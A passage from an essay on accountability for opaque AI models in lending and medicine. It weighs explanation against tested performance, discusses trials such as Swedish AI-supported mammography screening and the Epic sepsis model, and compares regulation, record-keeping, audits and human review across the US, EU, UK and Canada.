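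Some financial supervisors have moved in this direction. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to treat a model they bought as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it. The international insurance supervisors suggest that insurers could use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models, and should consider simpler models where the risks are high. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let supervisors ask developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in various scenarios. This is close to Rudin's weaker proposal, which seems better than her stronger one because the accuracy gap varies so much between datasets.

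Neither proposal settles what a bank should do when the opaque model is clearly more accurate. The stronger one forbids the opaque model only when a readable model is equally accurate, and the weaker one only reveals the difference in accuracy. A gain of 3 AUC points usually allows a lender to approve more people who will repay without accepting more defaults. A readable scorecard lets applicants check every point behind a refusal, but some of the people it refuses would have got the loan from the opaque model.

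## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

Suppose the bank could try its scorecard and an opaque model on the same 1,000 applications, with cut-offs that give the same default rate among the people it accepts. The scorecard approves 600 people who would repay, and the opaque model approves 640. If the bank keeps the scorecard, it wrongly refuses 40 more creditworthy people, though it sends each of them a letter with the true reasons for the refusal.

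Supporters of the permissive view think the 40 loans are worth more than the letters. They would still want safeguards to limit the damage from the model's errors. They would also want proof that the model does better than whatever it replaces on cases it has not seen, preferably in the setting where people will use it.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known defence of this view in 2019, writing about hospitals. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Few patients would have wanted their doctor to withhold either drug until someone could explain how it worked.

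London adds that explanations have often led medicine astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. This was easy to explain to patients, but trials eventually showed it was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped it early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

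A less accurate diagnostic model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for treatment. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" and would instead restrict each system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be reliable.

Even opponents of this view take the comparison with drugs seriously. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, but treats aspirin and lithium as the best objection to its own position. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think the comparison is misleading. They argue that anyone can swallow a pill, but only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways that the operator has to control. They infer that users of complex tools need some knowledge of the inner workings.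 But users mainly need to know when the tool is likely to fail, and testing can provide some of that knowledge. For example, a hospital can discover through testing that a model does badly on scans from older machines, even without knowing why.

Cinà and colleagues are more persuasive about what happens before a trial. Trials are slow and expensive, and most of those for new drugs fail. A developer who can see that a model relies on something clinically implausible can drop the model before any patients take part. Cinà and colleagues also see no need to choose between thorough testing and explanation, since a hospital can ask for both. London objects only to a blanket requirement for explanation, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

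Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that a preference for accurate but opaque systems may also be what London calls a "lethal prejudice". If doctors distrust an opaque system and ignore it, patients don't benefit from its accuracy. This is a good reason to test doctors and the system together instead of testing the software alone.

Two papers from 2021 extended the argument to explanations that a separate method adds to an opaque model. In one, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues accepted that these explanations can help describe a model's overall behaviour, but not that they can reassure a doctor about one patient. If a heat map highlights the kidney on a scan, the doctor cannot tell whether the model has recognised a kidney or is responding to something irrelevant in the same place. Cinà and colleagues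 reply that images are an especially hard case. If the highlighted inputs are body mass index and glucose level, a doctor can consider whether they are sensible grounds for the prediction.

Boris Babic and colleagues warned in *Science* that such explanations offer only a substitute for understanding. They wanted regulators to focus on whether a system is safe and effective when its intended users operate it.

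### Whether people meet the standard set for AI

Supporters of this view also complain of a double standard. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who decides whom to admit to intensive care partly on intuition or implicit bias that the doctor could not put into words. Hospitals accept decisions that can't be fully explained from doctors but hesitate to accept them from software. London points out that software is easier to check. A hospital can run a model on ten thousand old cases overnight and count its mistakes, which it could not do with a doctor.

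John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that it is hard to justify asking more of algorithms than of people. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2021 that a higher standard is right in some situations, including some in automated transport. Cars might be one such case, because many of them can run the same software. After a crash, a human driver may say that she mistook a cyclist for a shadow, and a court can usually work with that explanation. The engineers responsible for ten thousand cars with the same software need to know which part of it caused the mistake, or the other cars will repeat it.

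The same holds for a credit model that many lenders rent from one supplier. One loan officer's odd ideas affect one branch, but a flaw in the model affects every applicant in the same position at every lender that uses it. That is a reason to require more technical insight for the people who build and check the model, but it does not obviously entitle the applicant to a fuller explanation than a loan officer would give her. Vredenburgh's right to explanation avoids the charge of a double standard because it also applies to human bureaucracies.

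### The Swedish mammography trial

The best recent example of the evidence this view requires comes from breast screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned each woman to have her mammogram read either by two radiologists in the usual way or by radiologists using an AI system.

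The system is a neural network that rates each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read the mammograms rated 10, and one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, but it could not show why an image had scored 10. The radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests. In interim results, this arrangement cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

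The researchers mainly wanted to know how many women would develop an interval cancer, which is found between screenings and is often one that the previous screening missed. Counting the cancers found at screening could make the AI look better than it is, because some of those cancers would never have harmed anyone.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
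| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them. The researchers had aimed only to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant and did not come with more false alarms.

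A hospital can act on these figures without understanding the network. But the figures measure how radiologists performed when using the network, including the marks on the images, which are a crude explanation. The trial does not show whether the radiologists would have done as well without the marks. It also tested only one product in one country's screening programme.

A bank would find it hard to run such a trial, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and waiting a few years to see who repays. Without such an experiment, any evidence that an opaque credit model is more accurate comes mostly from people whom an earlier model approved.

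### What financial supervisors might accept

Financial supervisors also face the problem that some of their rules are based on the assumption that good results will make sense to people. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Dutch central bank and markets authority's example of banks that use their own models to calculate capital. These banks must produce estimates that are "plausible and intuitive", but an AI model can give a counter-intuitive estimate that is better. Many supervisors also scrutinise risky models more closely and count complexity as a risk, so the models that are hardest to explain face the heaviest demands for explanation.

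In a 2025 paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a waiver that would let a bank or insurer use a complex model that falls short of the normal standard of explainability, provided it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would take into account how risky the use is. The paper does not necessarily represent the views of the BIS.

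The firm would accept other burdens in exchange. It might have to test frequently whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, with outsiders doing some of the testing. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions. Where mistakes could seriously hurt customers or the firm, it would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly once a flaw appeared. This is demanding because a bank, for example, would need another way to make loan decisions the next morning.

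They suggest letting opaque models set a bank's capital only for certain kinds of exposure, or applying a stricter output floor. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their assets, weighted by risk, and a bank that estimates the weights itself has an incentive to make them low. The output floor in the international Basel III standard therefore prevents the bank's risk-weighted total from falling below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives £100 billion and the bank's model gives £60 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion. With a floor of, say, 85% for opaque models, it would have to use £85 billion.

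An output floor is a sensible safeguard because it works even if nobody discovers what is wrong with the model. It protects depositors and taxpayers from a bank that underestimates its risks, but it does not help applicants whom a credit model wrongly rejects. It is hard to think of an equivalent safeguard for them, short of requiring the bank to approve a minimum share of applicants.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) takes a more graded approach in its July 2025 paper on AI, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. The IAIS says supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where these affect customers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer might be allowed to use a complex system only if it also uses explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME.

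The IAIS suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high, but does not require them. An insurer that cannot make a model as explainable as desired should adopt and document other measures, such as stricter data management and human oversight. A system that may be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person. An insurer could therefore keep using an opaque model to price motor policies and refer unusual vehicles to an underwriter. The IAIS considers explainability especially important in claims decisions and disputes about them. It is reasonable to be stricter there, because a policyholder whose claim fails has already paid for the cover.

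### American bank guidance since April 2026

American bank regulators have moved further towards judging models by their results. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

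Under SR 26-2, validation includes assessing whether a model's design is sound. For some models, this may mean examining the theory behind them. For others, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore validate a neural network by comparing it with other models instead of using interpretability measures. Validators also compare a model's outputs with what later happened. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 5% risk of default, they check whether about 5% of the group defaulted.

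The OCC also withdrew older material, including its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the booklet's 2021 edition had called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. Banks still have to tell applicants why they were refused credit.

SR 26-2, which the regulators expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, is not enforceable. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more cautious, referring to non-compliance "alone". Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. This is awkward for anyone who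 would accept testing in place of explanation, because that approach works only if someone can require the tests.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, such as large language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies call these "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to control them through its own risk management. SR 26-2 therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications, but not a language model that reads the applicant's file and recommends a decision.

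In April, the OCC (2026) said that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request would impose no new rules, as The Financial Express (2026) noted in June, but would help the agencies decide whether to make any. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published by the consultancy CRA on 9 July, still described the request as planned. By early December, the agencies did not appear to have issued it.

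The OCC filled part of the gap itself. On 4 November it issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after a recent executive order's term for AI. The framework mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 omits, and it covers credit decisions. The OCC suggests that banks may rank systems by the consequences of failure, the freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents (OCC, 2026).

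The OCC's framework includes explainability as one of many possible risk factors, along with others such as whether a decision can be reversed. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. But it sets no expectations for banks, so a bank that lets a language model recommend loan decisions has little firm guidance from its supervisor about how to test the model.

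### When good results do not carry over to a new place

A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in another. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) quotes the objection that AI models are different, because a change in the patients or the data can severely reduce their performance, even in another hospital in the same city. If so, a good trial is weaker evidence for a model than for a drug.

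The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that Epic supplied to many American hospitals along with their electronic health records. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 stays in their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alarm in 18% of stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases. About one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

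Supporters of explanation and supporters of testing can both use this case. The model was a form of logistic regression, simple enough for an expert to read, but Epic kept it secret. An outsider with access might have noticed that it relied on orders for antibiotics. Doctors usually place those orders once they suspect an infection, so the model was partly predicting what they already suspected. When Epic revised the model in 2022, the news site STAT reported that the new version relied less on these orders.

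However, the Michigan researchers exposed the problem by testing the model. They compared its predictions with outcomes and did not need its formula. The weak point was that hospitals had adopted the model based on the supplier's figures, and Epic later advised them to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. A hospital that relies on tested performance has to repeat the test locally, and again when its patients or equipment change. Small hospitals may not have enough sepsis cases to do that well.

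### The people a better average leaves out

The 40 extra loans in the opening example are a net figure. The opaque model might approve 60 good borrowers the scorecard would have refused, and refuse 20 it would have approved. If our applicant is one of the 20, she is worse off even though the bank now makes fewer mistakes overall.

A defender of the opaque model can answer that the 60 had just as good a complaint against the scorecard. Their files were correct and the reasons in their letters were true, but neither fact would have got them a loan. Every lending method wrongs somebody, and it seems better to use the one that wrongs fewer people.

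That is a good answer when the mistake comes from the limits of prediction, but it is weaker when the applicant could have corrected the mistake, for example if her file included somebody else's debt.

The case for putting tested performance ahead of explanation is stronger for diagnosis than for decisions about who gets something scarce. A woman having a mammogram and the hospital screening her both want a correct result. When two patients need the last bed in intensive care, however, their interests conflict, and the one who is refused can ask why the hospital chose the other. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) accepts London's point that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works, but argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. Decisions about loans and benefits are more like allocating the bed than reading the mammogram, although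 a bank can lend to both applicants if it thinks both will repay.

A bank with an opaque model could instead let every refused applicant ask a loan officer to review their file. This would catch some mistakes without anyone having to explain the model. But if neither the applicant nor the officer knows which items lowered the score, they have to check all of them, and the officer could miss an £8,000 debt recorded in error because it is in the applicant's name and looks ordinary.

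## The view that accountability comes from records, audit and named responsibility

The loan officer reviewing the refused application could have caught the mistaken £8,000 debt if the bank had recorded where the figure came from. The credit agency might have matched the debt to the applicant by name alone, and its entry might show someone else's date of birth. To spot this, the officer would need the entry and enough time to read it, but would not need to know how the model weighs debt against income.

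Some people conclude from cases like this that accountability depends mostly on the organisation around the model. People at the bank chose the model, signed the data contract, set the cut-off and decided how long an officer could spend on each file. On this view, accountability requires that an outsider can later find out who did what and make that person, or the bank, answer for it.

Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) treats traceability as the link between records and accountability. An organisation has to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. A log of every score the bank's model has produced would cover only the first of these. A court could not learn from it why the bank started using a neural network or who decided that the network was good enough.

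### Reviewing the process instead of the model

English courts have long reviewed decisions by officials whose minds nobody can inspect. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes treating automated decisions in much the same way. A judge who reviews a refused benefit asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, avoided any appearance of bias and made the decision instead of leaving it to someone else. The judge generally doesn't ask whether the official reached the right answer. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although withholding them can sometimes be unlawful.

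Most of these questions still make sense when an agency uses a model. To check relevance, a reviewer can look at which factors the developers selected, what data they trained the model on and what the agency entered for this claimant. Cobbe and colleagues say the reviewer can do this without understanding how the model works. That seems too optimistic because, as they point out, a model can reconstruct an irrelevant factor from relevant ones, such as ethnicity from an address. The list of inputs would not show this, so the reviewer would also have to test the model's outputs.

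Cobbe and colleagues also think that explanations leave too much work to the person affected, who has to understand the model, spot the flaw and complain, often after having had no real choice about dealing with the system. Williams and colleagues add that whoever gives an explanation chooses what goes into it and may leave out the awkward part. If a process is reviewable, the person asking the questions can decide what to look at. They consider this "answerability", the duty to give an account when asked, to be the core of accountability.

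Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The commissioning stage covers the board minutes, contracts and impact assessments written before anyone collects data. They think organisations often fail to keep such records simply because it doesn't occur to anyone that they will be needed.

Supporters of this view don't want organisations to record everything. An important page can get lost in a huge file, which may also expose the private lives of the people in it. Which records to keep depends on who is likely to ask for them. A regulator checking compliance needs different records from a court deciding who should pay for harm, and both need records they can understand.

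### What a record of one loan decision must hold

A usable record of the applicant's refusal might look like this.

| Item | Entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Income £30,000, from payslips. Debts £12,000, from a credit agency's report of 3 March | Whether the facts were right |
| Model version | Version 4.2, with a link to its training data and test results | Whether the bank had validated this version |
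| Score and threshold | Predicted risk 0.60. The bank refuses anyone above 0.25 | Whether the bank followed its own rule |
| Explanation shown | To the officer, a chart with debt as the largest factor. To the applicant, "Amount of existing debt. Income." | What each of them could have noticed |
| Human action | Officer opened the file at 09:14:05 and confirmed the refusal at 09:14:16 | Whether anyone really reviewed it |
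| Approver | Head of credit risk, who approved version 4.2 and the threshold on 1 February | Who has to answer for the model |

Suppose she complains to an ombudsman, whose investigator asks the bank for this record and checks the inputs first. The £12,000 consists of a £4,000 card balance and an £8,000 loan, and the agency's entry for the loan has a different date of birth from the application.

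The investigator then has to find out whether the mistake changed the decision. The bank reruns version 4.2 on the stored inputs and gets 0.60 again, which suggests that it has the right inputs and model version. When it changes the debts to £4,000, the model returns 0.25, and the bank would have made the loan. The bank could produce this counterfactual explanation only because it had kept the inputs and the exact version of the model.

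The investigator still has to determine who should answer for the mistake. The officer confirmed the refusal after 11 seconds without opening the credit report, but the bank's staffing records show a target of 900 files per eight-hour shift, or 32 seconds each. The approval papers also include a warning from the credit agency that matching by name alone produces errors. The investigator now has questions for the manager who set the target and for the head of credit risk, who read the warning and went ahead.

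The investigator can also ask the bank to search its logs for every other applicant whose debts the agency matched by name alone. Most of them probably never complained, because a letter that lists "amount of existing debt" looks plausible to anyone who has some. Perhaps the best argument for records over individual explanations is that investigators can use records to find these people.

All this depends on the bank recording what staff actually did. Cobbe and colleagues warn that written procedures often differ from daily practice, so officers may not read every credit report even if the bank's manual requires it.

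Real records are often worse than the one in the table. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems in various industries. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, but 16% had found problems in the records, such as missing details or inconsistencies. Almost a quarter said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent said colleagues had made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

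Chappidi and colleagues recruited these people online, and most had no more than five years' experience, so the percentages may not hold for banks or hospitals. Of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were good. Still, the story about the audit is a reason to store logs where the people they describe cannot edit them.

### Audits from inside and outside

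In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argue that a company's own auditors should examine a system while colleagues are still building it, when the company can still abandon it. An ombudsman, by contrast, investigates only after a bank has refused somebody. They also argue that external auditors see too little. These auditors can often only send a system inputs and look at the outputs, because the company protects the training data and earlier versions as trade secrets.

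Their proposal borrows from industries that have done this for longer. American law requires makers of medical devices to document their design process. For each device, the maker keeps a design history file that records every review and change, along with a risk assessment that it must update as new risks appear. A hospital that bought a diagnostic model with such a file could check whether the developer had tested the model on scans from older machines.

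Financial auditing shows the limits of relying on records. When companies began to computerise their accounts in the 1950s, auditors went on checking the paperwork by hand, which they called auditing "around the computer". Pressure to audit the systems themselves grew in the 1970s after the scandal at Equity Funding, which had used computers to help it invent insurance policies, with convincing files for policyholders who did not exist. Auditors would miss a fraud like that if they only confirmed that records were complete, so they also have to check some entries against evidence from outside the company.

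The obvious weakness of internal auditors is that they work for the company that wants to launch the product. Raji and colleagues, eight of whom were at Google, accept that outside experts face less pressure from the company, and see internal audits as a complement to external ones. They suggest that a fixed, published method makes the results harder to ignore or distort.

This problem is smaller in banking than in most industries because a supervisor can demand the internal auditors' report and ask what the bank did in response. In Bovens's terms, the supervisor is a forum. A technology company that audits itself against its own principles has no such forum unless it creates one.

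### Logs, instructions and overseers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns much of this view into law. The duties below are among the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems and do not apply before December 2027.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions covering purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to read the logs |
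| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can interpret, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

The law is vague about what a log should contain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended and who verified the result. For a credit model, the logs need only cover events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. Engineers can interpret this broadly. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving each dataset a unique identifier and logging enough about training to reconstruct how developers produced the model.

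*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough for decisions that people and AI make together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and system, whether anyone exercised oversight, and who was responsible for the final decision. This is a proposed reading of Article 12, and a court or regulator may read it less strictly.

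Six months is also a short time. An applicant who complains seven months after her refusal could find that the logs have been deleted. CK's case against the Austrian credit agency lasted more than five years. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which should mean much longer for a mortgage. The version of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires financial firms to keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so the six-month minimum matters more for a benefits agency than for a bank.

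According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for deployers must include the accuracy the provider found in testing, the circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. A lender that buys a credit model will therefore be able to hold the supplier to specific claims. If the provider states in the instructions that it never tested the model on people with short credit histories, the lender will also find it hard to claim it didn't know this after refusing thousands of them.

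The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The people overseeing a system need competence, training, support and the authority to act. A deployer that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks meet the general duty to monitor by following the governance rules in financial services law, so in practice the banking supervisor's attitude will matter a great deal.

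An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to produce an organisation chart when asked for evidence of human oversight. Some deployers may think this already makes them compliant. The article recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person may decide, when they should intervene and whom they should alert.

### Making a senior manager responsible

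Britain goes further by making individuals answerable to the regulators. Since 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required each bank to give the regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. Insurers and other financial firms joined the regime later. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the responsible manager by showing that they failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over his supervision of an outsourced computer migration.

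The regime gives managers a selfish reason to care about records. The head of credit risk who approved version 4.2 will want to show that she read the test results, asked about the warning and had a sensible reason for going ahead. Without records, she has little evidence that she took reasonable steps. The danger is that she collects records to protect herself and doesn't read them.

No senior manager role exists specifically for AI, so firms have to assign responsibility for it to existing roles. The Prudential Regulation Authority has helped a little. Since May 2024, it has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital to make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk in general.

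Members of Parliament (MPs) thought this left too much unclear. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, for guidance on who should be accountable for harm caused through AI. The FCA published a review of AI in retail finance in July. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) notes that the review followed MPs' criticism of the regulators. The review is not binding, and the senior managers regime remains the main way to hold an individual accountable for a bank's model.

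Canada's approach concentrates on the firm. Under *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027, OSFI, the federal supervisor of banks and insurers, expects firms to identify their models, rate the risk of each one and manage it accordingly. According to Mondaq, the current version covers only deposit-taking institutions, while the new one covers all federally regulated financial firms and prohibits no type of model. The new guideline applies to models built with any technology, whereas the American guidance SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

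Firms asked for three years to prepare for OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, according to the letter published with it, and got just under twenty months. They also asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some for each stage of a model's life, so Canada does not treat records as a replacement for explanations. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, describes the task as proving to regulators how a firm's AI makes decisions. A bank that uses a neural network will probably have to do this largely with evidence of how it chose, tested and monitored the model.

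### Models bought from a supplier

These rules are all harder to follow when a firm uses a supplier's model. The firm can log what it sent to the supplier and what came back, but it may not know what data the model was trained on or whether the supplier has recently changed it. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it. A third of all AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years earlier.

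In the same survey, 84% of firms had made somebody accountable for their approach to AI. If the same firms answered both questions, at least 30% had an accountable person but only a partial understanding of what that person was accountable for. The appointment still has some use because the manager can answer for signing the contract, but she can't say much about the model itself unless the supplier cooperates.

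The people affected can find it even harder to get information. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it. They recommend contracts that let the buyer audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. A large bank may be able to insist on such terms, but a small credit union renting a model from one of the biggest AI companies probably can't.

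Regulators can address this by placing the burden on the buyer, as Canada does, or on the supplier. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) explains that the guideline applies to all models, whether a firm built or bought them, so a vendor's refusal to share information should not be an acceptable excuse. Article 13 of the AI Act instead requires the supplier to provide information before the buyer asks.

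In the United States, a federal health rule known as HTI-1 also places duties on suppliers. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, training data and test results. A hospital considering a sepsis model could use this information to judge whether the developer had tested it on patients like its own. In December 2025 the health department's technology office proposed removing this requirement as part of a deregulation package. The requirement stands until a final rule removes it, but hospitals would be unwise to rely on it and should require the same information in their contracts.

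A separate American law from 2016 exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration relaxed its interpretation of this exemption in January 2026. Developers still have an incentive to show the basis for their software's recommendations, although those that prefer to keep it secret can seek approval for the software as a device.

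### Doubts about the human in the loop

Many rules rely on a person, often called a human in the loop, to check the model's output before it takes effect. The officer who reviews 900 applications in a shift has this role, with 32 seconds for each file. At ten minutes each, an officer could review only 48, and the bank would need almost nineteen times as many officers. A bank that automated to save money is unlikely to hire them.

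Financial authorities have begun to publicly question the safeguard of keeping a human in the loop. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. Their remarks did not change any rule, but they fit the senior managers regime, under which a manager remains responsible for the lending system even if nobody looks at an individual loan.

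Academics had reached similar conclusions earlier. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to carry out the oversight these policies require. Green feared that such policies give agencies an excuse to adopt flawed systems, and proposed requiring agencies to show in advance that their form of oversight works. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the person nearest to the system, who had little control over it. Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

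The AI Act is meant to keep oversight from becoming a formality. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to disregard or reverse a system's output and to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. But an officer who is aware of this tendency can still have only 32 seconds to review the output.

Some human review is still worth keeping. Officers could thoroughly examine a random sample of 48 files a day, plus any case in which the applicant disputes the facts, while the model decides the rest. The manager could use the sample to estimate how often the data or the model is wrong. This arrangement might satisfy the executives at the Bank of England, but in the EU most of the decisions would then be solely automated and fall under the GDPR's stricter rules.

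### Agents that take many steps

A credit model turns one application into one score, so the record of a decision can fit in a short table. An AI agent might read the applicant's payslips, query two credit agencies, look up how it treated a similar case last month, email her for a missing document and then recommend a refusal. Each step affects the next, and a mistake in reading the payslip could be hard to find among twenty later actions that were all reasonable given the wrong figure.

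*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) examines an agent that can use files and tools on its own. It says an investigator would need to reconstruct the agent's inputs, intermediate decisions, use of memory and calls to other software. A log of the final recommendation alone would be nearly useless. The bank also has to store what the agent saw at each step, because the credit agency may have updated its file since then and the agent may take different steps if it is run again.

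The chance of a gap in the record grows with the number of steps in a decision. If the bank records each step correctly 99% of the time and the failures are independent, it will have a complete record of only about 82% of twenty-step decisions.

It can also be hard to tell who authorised an agent's action. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a NIST security principle that it should be possible to trace an action to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". If an officer asks an agent to "sort out this application" and the agent emails the applicant's employer, it is unclear whether the officer authorised the email. Unless the bank limits in advance what the agent may do without asking and records each approval, the log will show accurately what the agent did, but nobody will accept responsibility for it.

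Some uses of AI leave no log. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one participant described users copying AI-generated content into their work with no trace of where it came from. If a loan officer pasted a loan file into a chatbot and typed its conclusion into the bank's system, the record would attribute the decision to her alone.

### A complete record of a decision nobody understands

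The investigator in the example was lucky that the fault was in the data. If all £12,000 of the debt had belonged to the applicant and the officer had spent ten minutes on the file, every entry in the record would be correct, and the investigator could trace the decision but not understand it.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* calls the missing quality comprehensibility, meaning that someone still understands what the whole system does, particularly as AI-generated parts accumulate. It combines this with traceability in a single dimension because both require an organisation to know and be able to explain what its system does. The loan example suggests keeping them separate, since a bank can still have perfect records after the last engineer who understood the system has left. *From Traceability to Justifiability* makes a similar distinction for AI agents that write software. Records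 show how a result relates to the steps before it, but someone still has to judge whether those steps were justified.

The records help with that judgement. With the stored inputs and model version, an analyst can compute SHAP values or rerun the model with other incomes, which would be impossible if the bank had overwritten the model. It is harder to check whether 0.60 is a reasonable estimate, because the bank has no recent borrowers with similar scores.

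The investigator can then ask the head of credit risk why she chose to rely on a model whose individual refusals she cannot justify. She might have a good answer, such as evidence from a trial in which the bank lent to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. That would explain her own decision, and a supervisor concerned mainly with whether the bank manages its risks might accept it.

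The applicant would still not know why the bank refused her, and the answer would not meet the CJEU's standard for solely automated decisions. So the objection succeeds against anyone who would replace explanations with records entirely. Regulators could reduce the problem by imposing consequences on approvers who answer "we don't know". A head of credit risk who expected to be asked why an applicant was refused would have a strong reason to choose a model she could explain, or at least to use the opaque one only for decisions that nobody is likely to contest.

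## Whether explanations are true of the model

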